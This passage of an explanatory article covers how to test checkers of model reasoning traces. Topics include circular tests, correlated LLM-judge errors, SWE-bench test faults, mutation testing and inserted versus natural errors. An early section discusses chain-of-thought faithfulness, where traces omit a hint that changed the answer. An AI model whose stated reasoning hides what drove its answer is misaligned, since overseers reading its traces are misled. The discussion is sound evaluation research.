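The choice of classifier can change which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under the judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Young had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which classifier was more accurate. Young recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range.

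A developer can use a fake to make this choice explicit before running a real model. Suppose the hint for the apples problem is that a professor believes the answer is 46. The fake always copies the hinted answer, so the developer knows that the hint caused it, and the fake can write three kinds of trace:

| Trace ending in 46 | Mentions the hint | Gives it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| The professor says 46, and I trust the professor | yes | yes |
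| The professor says 46. I worked it out myself and also get 46 | yes | no |
| I worked it out and get 46 | no | no |

The second row forces the developer to decide what the classifier is supposed to detect, and to label the trace accordingly.

### Does leaving out the hint make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint-based tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A trace is a short summary of a large computation, so it has to leave things out. A trace that omits the hint may still describe other steps the model used.

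They tested three fairly small models, and the hint-based test classed at least 80% of the influenced traces as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those traces. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. By that standard, the reasoning in those cases had mattered to the answer. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the same two researchers had found in their benchmark that the filler test often points to the wrong explanation. However, they used a single ellipsis here, which they consider more reliable than a long row of dots.

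Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for one model at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata or in the formatting of examples, extra samples made little difference. They interpret the rise as a sign that many of the original traces were merely incomplete.

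Much of this dispute depends on how faithfulness is defined. Barez and colleagues require a trace to disclose every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation. A hint that changes the answer seems to be a critical cause, so by their definition a trace that omits it is unfaithful even if the rest is accurate.

The sampling result also matters less to someone who has to rely on a single trace. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of 16 will mention it, but a person who reads only one will miss the hint 87% of the time.

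## Finding assumptions shared by checker, traces and labels

A developer who writes three kinds of trace for the professor hint knows she is deciding what her classifier should detect. More often, an assumption gets into both a checker and its test without anyone deciding anything. The test is then circular. This usually happens in one of five ways:

| How the test becomes circular | Sign | Remedy |
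|---|---|---|
| One person writes the rule and the fixtures | The author can predict every verdict from the code, without reading the problems | Someone who hasn't seen the rule writes some of the flawed traces |
| One model writes the traces, the labels and the verdicts | Agreement drops when a person relabels a sample | People or a prover assign the labels |
| The author copies labels from the checker's current output | No fixture has ever failed on the day it was added | A person labels each trace before the checker sees it |
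| The author discards traces the checker gets wrong | Every discarded trace is one where checker and label disagreed | A reviewer also rereads traces where they agreed |
| The author tunes the checker on the traces that later score it | The score drops on new traces | The author sets some traces aside and never tunes on them |

The equation checker's author made the first of these mistakes in her forty traces. A language model in her place can make the same mistake and also mislabel the traces. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had strong models from several providers grade other models' multiple-choice answers, using their own answers as the key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever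 its own answer was wrong. The overrating tended to be worse for models from the judge's own provider.

Copying labels from the checker is fine for regression tests, as long as nobody later mistakes the saved verdicts for the truth.

Discarding traces is harder to recognise as a mistake, because some of them are bad data. In the earlier example with independent errors, the checker is wrong on 20 of 100 traces, the label on 10 and both on 2, so the checker and label disagree on 26. An author who discards all 26 as bad data is left with 74 traces on which the two always agree.

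A more careful author rereads the 26 disagreements and corrects the 8 wrong labels among them. Agreement rises from 74% to 82%, close to the checker's true accuracy of 80%. But suppose the checker, still 80% accurate, was wrong on all 10 mislabelled traces. Agreement then starts at 90%, and rereading the 10 disagreements turns up no wrong labels, because the checker agreed with all of them. To find them, the author would have to reread some of the traces where checker and label agreed.

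*TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai et al., 2026) uses an automatic filter that carries a similar risk. The system writes exam questions about data such as heart recordings and share prices. One model writes a question template, a model judges whether it is valid, and the system discards the template if weaker models outscore stronger ones on it. Gwiazda and colleagues assume such a template is faulty, and it often is. But the filter also removes valid questions that stronger models get wrong more often, so the finished exam is not good evidence that stronger models are better at everything it tests.

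Tuning can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a developer tries thirty versions of a judge's prompt on the same 100 traces, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 88% on average. Versions of one prompt share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but the best score would still be too high.

### Search systems scored by their own ranker

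*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much circularity can distort a result. The study used search systems that research groups had submitted to TREC RAG 2024, a shared task. For each query, a system returns a ranked list of documents. Human assessors and UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model, both graded documents for relevance. Either set of grades can be used to compute NDCG, a score between 0 and 1 that is high when the most relevant documents come first.

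Dietz and colleagues scored the top 60 of the 75 systems with each of the two sets of grades. They then re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades, keeping the original order for ties, and scored the new lists the same way.

| | Original systems | Re-ranked systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems that UMBRELA and people put in opposite order | 8% | 18% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.84 | 0.63 |

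Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. After re-ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, which would leave almost no room for improvement. With the human grades, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

The re-ranking improved the systems according to the human grades, so UMBRELA was useful inside a search system. It was also a reasonable judge of systems that mostly contained nothing like it. It was a bad judge only when it scored systems that had already used its grades.

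This is an extreme case because the same grades determined both the sorting and the scoring. A real system would probably use a similar model or prompt, which would have a weaker effect. One of the original systems already included a language-model evaluator, and it scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's grades and 0.63 with human grades.

Dietz and colleagues also report that tau was only 0.44 among the top 20 re-ranked systems. Most of that drop may instead be because the best systems are close together and hard to rank. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *DoGMaTiQ* that an earlier analysis by Clarke and Dietz found a tau of just 0.51 for the top 20 of the original systems.

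The same problem arises when a developer uses a reasoning-checker to choose training solutions, as Zhang did, or to pick the best of several solutions to submit. The model's score on that checker will rise whether or not its reasoning has improved, so the developer needs to measure the reasoning another way.

### When the test follows one solution

A test can also share an assumption with a reference solution. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a reported fault in a real project. The model receives the report and the code and has to write a fix. The tests that judge this fix come from the same code change as the developers' own fix. The developers' fix is therefore bound to pass, which doesn't show whether a different correct fix would pass too.

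OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any faults they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

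| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which insist on details of the implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check functions the description didn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

According to the page's summary, all 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, but the breakdown doesn't quite support this. The clear cases are the 35.5% with narrow tests. In one of them, the tests import the function `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. If a model fixes the fault without using that name, the tests fail with an import error.

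Wide tests can also reject a solution that meets every requirement in the problem description. For example, one code change fixed three faults in a SymPy function. The problem described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Counting wide tests as well, 54.3% of the audited problems had tests that could reject a correct solution. OpenAI doesn't describe the other 5.1% in enough detail to tell whether their tests could too.

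These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty problems mean that at least 16.4% of all 500 are faulty. The selection also made the audit better at finding tests that reject good solutions than tests that accept bad ones, since o3 would tend to pass tests that accept bad solutions.

When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, partly to exclude those with overly specific tests. But an unstated requirement is easy to miss when the only solution at hand meets it. OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, again including overly strict tests.

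Passing a narrow test may even be a sign that the answer was in the model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. A judge model inside a checker may also have been trained on public fixtures and their labels. The developer would then have unknowingly tuned her checker on the test.

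For the apples problem, a developer working from the usual solution might require every sound trace to contain the number 24. That test would reject a trace that calculates 48 + 20 = 68 and then 68 / 2 = 34, adding twice the 10 apples before halving. These steps are justified if the trace includes the reason for adding 20. Writing two solutions with different intermediate numbers before writing the test would show the developer that a sound trace doesn't have to contain 24.

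### Do separate authors help?

Having one person write the checker and another write the fixtures might help. Software engineers tested a similar idea in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. This works best if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) examined 27 versions of a program, written independently from one specification. The engineer Jack Ganssle says each version went through a million tests, and he quotes the paper's conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later reported that the versions were individually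 very reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input far more often than would be expected if their failures had been independent.

The experiment used a single problem, and Knight and Leveson stress in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they tested only whether failures were statistically independent. The result is therefore narrower than some readers have assumed, and it does not show that extra versions are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that several versions can still improve reliability when their failures are correlated.

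The same review cites Bishop's finding that gaps and ambiguities in the specification were an important source of shared faults. With a reasoning-checker, if the instructions ask for "a trace with an unjustified step" but don't mention omitted steps, the checker's author and the fixtures' author may both decide to ignore omissions. Minor differences in the development environment probably won't prevent this, since Brilliant and colleagues concluded that they would do little to reduce such faults. A separate fixture author is still worth having because she won't share all of the checker author's habits, but she should work from the problems, not from a description of the checker.

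### Do separate models help?

Language models share many errors too. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

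*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on a task much like checking a reasoning step. Given two sentences, each judge decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

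Some of those shared errors may be reasonable readings, because people disagreed about many of the items too. But in Kohli's analysis, shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

A formula from survey statistics expresses such results as an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For Kohli's nine judges, r was 0.391, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

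Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much independent information as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues warn that the formula behind the 1.4 figure measures a panel's independent information and doesn't predict the accuracy of its majority vote.

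Suppose a checker uses one of these models, a second model writes the labels, and each is wrong on 8% of traces. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of traces, and the tester would miss about one in twelve of the checker's errors because the label was wrong too. If both were wrong on the same trace 7.7 times as often, or on 4.9% of traces, the tester would miss more than 60% of the checker's errors. The checker and the labels would then disagree on about 6% of traces, compared with nearly 15% if the errors were independent. These figures assume that the result for pairs of responses also holds for reasoning traces, which nobody has shown.

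A weaker model may make more independent errors. In the same experiments, the correlation between the errors of a frontier model and those of a small open-weight one was 0.07. But the small models were right 66% of the time on average, so their labels would be poor. Adding five of them to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges, but the combined vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

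Changing the model family can still help when the problem comes from one family. Li and colleagues used language models to write question-and-answer items for scoring long research reports. Of the 59 systems they scored, ten used a Llama-based method that planned its reports around similar items. Items written by Llama inflated the scores of those ten systems, but items written by Claude did not. The rank correlation (tau) with the ranking from human-written items was 0.319 for the Llama items and 0.734 for the Claude items.

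Li and colleagues attribute much of this gap to circularity, but the Llama items were also less tailored to the people requesting the reports. When they compared both sets with a ranking that people had produced entirely by hand, tau was 0.505 for each. The Claude items still scored higher, 0.383 to 0.287, on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems. Li and colleagues expect that if the ten systems had used Claude, the Claude items would have inflated the systems' scores instead.

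### Is a model judging a model always circular?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, call the justification "circular by construction" when one language model evaluates another. Their argument concerns systems in which a model calls tools and treats whatever they return as an observation. A database query does return an observation, but if the tool is another language model, it returns another claim. Passing through the tool makes the claim look better supported, although nobody has learned anything new about the world. They think changing the model can't solve this problem, because a stronger model would only produce a better claim.

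Romanchuk and Bondar present this as a theorem with three assumptions: the system treats model and tool outputs as the same kind of statement, it accepts every tool result as an observation, and these statements can affect whether it accepts a claim. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover systems that separate observations and deterministic calculations from generated text, and they offer no experiments.

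The argument is convincing for a judge that nobody has compared with anything except other models, but it goes too far if it means that a judge's verdict can never be evidence. The verdicts of Hossain and colleagues' frontier judges matched the reference labels more than 90% of the time, and a verdict from a judge with that record makes the conclusion more likely to be true. However, the tester knows the record only because she has labels from elsewhere, so the verdict's value as evidence depends on those labels.

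Human labels can supply this outside check, provided the labellers don't see a model's verdict first. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people shown a model's answer tended to adopt it even when it was wrong. They suggest inserting deliberately wrong labels to see whether reviewers object. In one of their case studies, a language-model evaluator at Valence, an AI coaching company, rated the coaching more highly than people did. Valence now uses separate models for writing and scoring, and calibrates the scores against human labels. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend a small set of trusted labels for measuring accuracy and finding shared errors.

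A formal proof, as in Chi and Wang's logic traces, gives a stronger guarantee for each label, because a prover doesn't make a language model's mistakes about whether a step follows. But it can't make up for a poor choice of error types. Using a different model family is the easiest of these defences and the weakest. It is useful for removing a judge's bias toward its own family's output, but not as the only source of labels.

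### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a set of fixtures would detect bugs in a checker's code. The developer, or a tool, makes many copies of the checker, called mutants, and puts one small fault into each. The developer then runs the fixtures on each mutant, and the set exposes the mutant if any fixture fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants exposed, leaving out those whose fault could never change a verdict.

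Suppose the author of the equation checker starts with her forty traces. All the numbers are whole, and in each flawed trace she changed the result of the first equation by at least 2. She makes 50 mutants, including these six:

| Change to the checker | Do the forty traces expose it? |
|---|---|
| Multiplies where it should divide | yes, because it flags sound traces |
| Flags a trace only if every equation is false | yes, because it passes flawed traces |
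| Reads only the first equation | no |
| Accepts results that are off by 1 | no |
| Flags any trace that contains no equations | no |
| Reads the equations from last to first | no, because the verdicts stay the same |

In this invented example, the forty traces expose 36 of the 50 mutants. Two of the other 14 behave exactly like the original, so the mutation score is 36/48, or 75%. The remaining 12 show what is missing from the fixtures. The author adds three traces:

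- 48 / 2 = 24, 24 + 10 = 36 (flawed in the second equation)
- 48 / 2 = 25, 25 + 10 = 35 (flawed by only 1)
- Half of 48 is 24, and ten more makes 34 (sound, with no equations)

These expose all 12, which raises the mutation score to 100%. The original checker also gives the right verdict on all 43 traces. The author has made real progress, since her tests will now catch several bugs they would have missed.

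But the checker still passes the wrong-operation trace. It has no code that compares an operation with the problem, so there is no comparison to mutate and no surviving mutant to reveal the missing test trace. The mutation score is perfect even though the checker misses every wrong operation.

The usual procedure makes this worse because it requires the original program to pass all its tests before mutation starts. If the author adds the wrong-operation trace with the label "flawed", the original checker fails that test. She then has to improve the checker, set the trace aside as a known failure, or remove it. Removing it would restore her perfect score but discard the evidence that the checker misses this error.

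Mutation testing can't detect wrong labels either. If the author had copied all 43 labels from the checker's output, mistakes included, a mutant would still fail whenever its verdict differed from the original's. The score measures whether the fixtures detect changes in the checker's behaviour, not whether the original behaviour was right.

### An audit of assumptions

To find a missing check, the developer has to start from the reasoning the checker is supposed to judge. The developer can audit the checker this way in three steps.

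The tester first lists what must be true of a trace for the checker's verdict to be right. Some of these assumptions come from reading the code or the judge's prompt line by line, and others from asking what the checker never reads, such as the problem text, the units or the final sentence. It helps to have a second person add to the list, preferably someone who has read real traces.

For each assumption, she then writes a trace that violates it. Every row of the table uses the apples problem except the last, which uses a problem about a shop that opens at 10 o'clock and closes five hours later.

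| Assumption | Trace that violates it | Expected label | Equation checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operations fit the problem | 48 / 2 = 24, 24 − 10 = 14 | flawed | passes |
| The numbers come from the problem | 84 / 2 = 42, 42 + 10 = 52 | flawed | passes |
| The answer matches the last equation | 48 / 2 = 24, 24 + 10 = 34, so the shop has 43 | flawed | passes |
| The result comes after the equals sign | 26 = 48 / 2 and so 36 = 26 + 10 | flawed | passes |
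| Every equation uses ordinary arithmetic | On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 = 3, so it closes at 3 | sound | flags |

The equation checker gets all five traces wrong, but the developer chose them to defeat it, so it may still be right about most traces. She has to decide what to do about each row. She can easily add a check that the final answer matches the last equation, but checking whether the operations fit the problem may require a judge model. She could also exclude clock arithmetic from the problems the checker covers and say so in its documentation.

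Finally, the developer has the traces labelled by someone who has not seen the checker. This person receives the problems, the traces and a written definition of a sound trace, but not the checker's verdicts or the expected labels. The developer should mix in some ordinary traces, both sound and flawed, because a labeller who sees only strange ones will start guessing what each is meant to catch. She should also set aside some of the labelled traces before changing any code, so that she can score the revised checker on traces she did not use to improve it.

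If the labeller and the developer disagree about a trace, a second labeller should read it without knowing about the dispute. Suppose both labellers pass the trace that ends in 43 because they take the number for a typing error. The definition of a sound trace then needs a rule for slips in the final sentence, and the labellers should recheck similar traces before the developer changes the checker.

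## Whether results on inserted errors carry over to real model outputs

Suppose the revised checker catches 95% of the flawed traces in the developer's set. Most of those traces contain errors that somebody inserted on purpose. The developer wants to know how many natural errors the checker will catch, meaning mistakes a model makes on its own while solving a problem.

A checker may detect a smaller share of errors in real model outputs than of inserted errors, because the model makes kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to insert or makes familiar mistakes in places where they are harder to notice. Only a few studies have tested the same checker on both kinds of error, and the two sets of errors usually differ in other ways too.

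### Mistakes in the plan

Hegde's study of LLaMA-2 used only natural errors, but it is the closest match to the equation checker. Its "static detector" measures the share of stated equations that are true. It also checks whether the trace uses the numbers in the problem, whether it computes the quantity the problem asks for, and whether each step relies only on given or derived values. A classifier trained on 2,568 labelled traces uses these signals and the trace's wording to estimate the chance that the final answer is wrong.

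On 1,319 test problems, the detector flagged about half of the traces with wrong answers. Hegde describes it as strong on computation errors, but it did badly on two other types of failure:

| Type of trace | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 18.3% |
| Misread the question, then solved the wrong problem correctly | 28% |
| Chose a wrong plan, then carried it out correctly | 12% |

The detector flagged about 20% of the two types of failure combined, hardly more than the share of right answers it flagged. It flagged wrong plans slightly less often than right answers.

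Testing this detector on altered results would have tested it on the kind of error it detects best. Of the 1,068 failures in Hegde's training data, only 12.7% were computation errors within a good plan, while 47.5% were wrong plans and misreadings.

The figures for each type need some caution because Hegde sorted the failures with rules based on the same equations the detector uses. A wrong-plan failure has sound arithmetic by definition, so a detector that relies heavily on arithmetic was bound to have trouble with that group. The sorting rules don't explain why the group is so large, though, since most of this model's failures contained no false equation. A stronger model would probably have a different mix of failures.

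Inserted errors can also be in unusual places, because corrupting a step in the middle of a correct solution leaves a correct beginning. In Hegde's data, at most 16% of failures had a correct beginning followed by a false equation. When a trace did contain a false equation, it was in the first step about half the time. A checker that compares each step with the ones before it has no earlier steps to compare with when the error is in the first step.

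Hegde's second check, a metamorphic probe, shows that the choice of errors can also affect which checker looks useful. It turns the trace into a formula, changes one number in the problem, and compares the formula's result with the model's answer to the new problem. On the 847 traces it could test, the probe flagged 81.4% of wrong plans and misreadings and 83% of computation errors, but also 45.5% of traces with right answers. A test with only miscalculations would show the false rejections but not the probe's main advantage, detecting bad plans.

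Real outputs also exposed a bug in Hegde's parser, which read the minus sign in "60-20" as part of the second number and silently dropped the equation. The bug affected only 14 lines in 13 traces, so it was hard to notice. The developer's fixtures for the apples problem all have spaces around the minus sign, so they might never have revealed it.

### The same wrong line in a different place

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tried the obvious remedy, carefully studying a model's natural errors and inserting ones that looked the same, but this was not enough to elicit self-correction.

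Three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, were trained to solve four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. A fifth of the training traces contained between one and four inserted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. For example, a trace might give 9872 + 86380 as 106252, followed by those words and the correct sum, 96252.

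Wu and colleagues tested a model by cutting off a trace just after its first error and having the model continue. They counted the error as detected if the next step was the admission. Some errors came from the program that had supplied the training errors. Others were natural errors by another model that had the same starting point but was trained only on correct traces.

| Model and task | Inserted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
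|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The drop is less severe in the last row, but the share of errors the model went on to correct still fell from 99% to 40%. In a quarter of the failed corrections, the model repeated the original mistake.

The inserted errors seemed plausible. Wu and colleagues took 100 multiplication traces with natural errors from each sister model and had the program generate 10,000 errors for each wrong step. These included the model's exact wrong line in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2. They ran this test only on multiplication, so it doesn't explain the fall from 94% to 8% on Sudoku.

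It also does not show that the program put its errors in realistic places. Wu and colleagues gave the program the step where the sister model had gone wrong, but in the training data the program had chosen steps at random. A real model makes mistakes in calculations that are difficult for it. The same calculations may well be difficult for another version of that model, which would then accept the wrong result. An error inserted at random will more often be in a step that the model could have done correctly itself.

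If this explanation is right, the problem should mostly affect checkers that contain a language model. The equation checker will flag 9872 + 86380 = 106252 whoever wrote it and wherever it appears, as long as it can read the line. It could still miss natural errors of the wrong kind, such as the use of a wrong operation, but it would not miss an error because it occurs in a difficult place.

The experiment's results are hard to apply to checkers in general. The models were correcting reasoning in progress, and a separate checker told to find errors in a finished trace may behave differently. The models had also trained on inserted errors from the same program, so part of the drop is the usual fall in performance on unfamiliar data. A checker without that training might start lower and drop less. Wu and colleagues also didn't measure how often the models announced a mistake after a correct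 step, so the table shows sensitivity but not specificity.

They considered having a language model write more realistic errors, but in early experiments the model often admitted in the text that it was making a mistake, or made mistakes that looked unnatural. A developer who uses this method should search the traces for such admissions, because a checker could score well just by detecting them.

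### Errors in research papers

A larger study, *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap in much longer texts. It tested systems that use language models to review scientific papers. These systems closely resemble reasoning-checkers, since a reviewer has to judge whether a paper's steps support its conclusions.

Teo and colleagues had a language model insert contradictions into 257 papers from machine-learning and related conferences, producing 1,164 altered papers. They also had a model map how the statements in each paper supported one another. Contradictions of a main claim counted as the most serious, and those further from a main claim on the map counted as less serious. Their system wrote four reviews of each altered paper, and a contradiction counted as found if at least one review identified it. The system found more than 70% of the most serious contradictions.

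They then tried the systems on papers that their authors had withdrawn from a public archive because of an error. A language model compared each review with the author's withdrawal note, using either a strict rule that required an exact match or a looser one that accepted a similar problem:

| System | Exact match | Similar problem |
|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| AgentReview | 5.7% | 18.5% |
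| AI Reviewer | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| LLM-Review | 2.4% | 5.2% |

The gap between 70% and 16% to 26% is large, but the two sets of papers differ in other ways. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the review systems were designed for machine learning. Some withdrawal notes were also vague. One mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9, and although the review had criticised that lemma's proof, the strict rule didn't count this as a match. For inserted contradictions, the judge model was given the original and altered paragraphs, which showed exactly what the review had to find.

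The errors in the withdrawn papers also went unnoticed until after the papers were posted, so these errors may be unusually subtle. People wrote most or all of the papers, so the results don't directly show how well a system would detect a model's natural errors.

The inserted contradictions may have been easier to notice because they fitted badly into the text. Human raters examined 50 of them and found that 34% didn't flow from the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. Teo and colleagues expect this to make their benchmark easier than real reviewing. A developer can check her own traces for this problem by giving someone a mix of altered and unaltered ones and asking which are which. If that person can tell without working through the reasoning, a checker may be able to as well.

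### Does the better checker stay better?

A developer choosing between two checkers may not need accurate rates, as long as the one that does better on inserted errors also does better on natural ones. The evidence that rankings carry over is more encouraging. Teo and colleagues' system came first on both sets of papers. It found about four times as many of the most serious contradictions as the next best of the three other systems, but only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many of the errors in withdrawn papers.

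*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with a checker that labels each step of a trace true or false. The checker receives the correct final answer and searches for the set of labels that, together with that answer, is most probable according to a language model. The baseline gave a model the same information in an ordinary prompt and asked for the labels directly.

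In the main experiments, a program negated about half of the steps in correct traces. In a smaller experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote its own traces, including the mistakes. The table gives the share of steps labelled correctly, and its figures for inserted errors are for the same Qwen model.

| Task | Inserted: prompt | Inserted: search | Natural: prompt | Natural: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
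| Logic puzzles | 59% | 91% | 74% | 92% |
| Everyday questions | 52% | 94% | 59% | 86% |

The search still led on both tasks, but its lead fell from 32 points to 18 on the logic puzzles and from 42 to 27 on the everyday questions.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The labels for the natural traces came from GPT-4.1, not from people, and the experiment compared the search with only one baseline. Natural traces may also contain far fewer wrong steps than the corrupted ones. If 90% of the steps were right, a checker that marked every step right would score 90%, so the 92% can't be converted into sensitivity. Kim and colleagues call the results on natural errors preliminary.

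Some of the inserted errors also had visible markers. In the published examples, the program negated a few steps by putting "Not true:" or "Incorrect:" in front of them, so anyone could identify those steps as altered without knowing anything about the subject.

The difference between inserted and natural errors was larger when Kim and colleagues used the labels to repair traces. They trained a version of the checker that doesn't need the correct answer, reversed every step it marked false, and had the small Qwen model answer the logic puzzles again. This raised the share of right answers by 10 to 12 percentage points for traces with inserted errors, but only from 71.2% to 73.0% for natural traces. The gain was smaller partly because the natural traces had less to repair, but a developer relying on the inserted-error results would still have expected too large an improvement.

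An older study of code review shows that a ranking can also change. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. They used bugs that paid programmers had inserted and natural bugs that programmers had already found during ordinary rating work. Raters preferred the model's critiques to human critiques more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs and 63% of the time on code with natural bugs.

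The basic version of CriticGPT missed far fewer inserted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT did, but its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to its caution, since it made fewer claims and a larger share of them were correct. The measures also differed, with inserted bugs scored on whether the critique mentioned a particular bug and natural bugs on whether it left out any serious problem. A version that searched through many possible critiques was more complete than ChatGPT on natural bugs as well. These models are long out of date, but the study is still one of the few to test the same checker on both kinds of error.

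Inserted errors can be harder to find than natural ones. In one study, programmers had to check that an existing critic missed each bug they inserted in at least one of three attempts, and people found these bugs harder to spot than the natural ones. The natural set contained only bugs that a person had already caught, so it left out the hardest natural bugs.

Inserted errors also helped with training. Critics trained without them did worse on both inserted and natural bugs, probably because raters agreed more about a critique's quality when they knew which bug it should mention. So Wu and colleagues' negative result doesn't mean that training on inserted errors never helps with natural ones.

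A developer could find out more from a comparison that changes one thing at a time. She would need three sets of flawed traces for the same problems:

- natural errors from the model she plans to check
- the same wrong steps, inserted into that model's sound traces and carried through to the end
- her usual inserted errors

If the checker does worse on the first set than on the second, the surrounding reasoning probably makes natural errors harder to detect. If it does worse on the second set than on the third, she has been inserting the wrong kinds of errors. This problem is easier to fix than the first because she can copy more of the model's own mistakes.

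### Test sets of model-made errors

Developers who can't label many traces themselves can use an existing dataset of natural errors. ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in 2024, contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to math problems, mostly at competition level. Open models wrote the solutions, and human experts marked the first wrong step in each or recorded that there was none.

The Qwen team found that the process reward models of the time generally did poorly on problems harder than those in the two most common training sets. General-purpose models prompted to criticise each step did better. So even among natural errors, results on easy problems did not carry over well to hard ones.

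*Hard2Verify*, published by Salesforce researchers in October 2025, uses solutions from models that were then at the frontier. The problems are recent and open-ended, so a checker can't rely on a short final answer. Human annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. Of the 29 checkers tested, the open ones performed worse than the closed ones, with a few exceptions.

These sets avoid the problem of artificial errors, but the errors still come from particular models. A checker's results on a 2024 model's mistakes may be a poor predictor of its results on a 2026 model that no longer makes most of them. The sets also cover only mathematics. A developer who relied on them for a model that writes legal or medical reasoning would be assuming that her model makes similar mistakes and that her checker handles them equally well there.

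A judge model may also have been trained on a public set. A small private set of outputs from the developer's own model can help detect this, because a checker that does much better on the public set may have memorized it.

### A parallel from medicine

Medical researchers have known about a similar problem for decades. They can evaluate a new test for a disease by trying it on patients who definitely have the disease and on healthy volunteers. This is convenient because everyone's diagnosis is known in advance. But doctors will use the test on people whose diagnosis is uncertain. Some will have an early form of the disease, and others will have a different illness with similar symptoms. Both groups are harder to classify than the people in the study.

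Lijmer and colleagues (1999) measured the effect in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = (sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)) × (specificity / (1 − specificity))

Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group reported ratios about 3.0 times as high as studies of people who had come for a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

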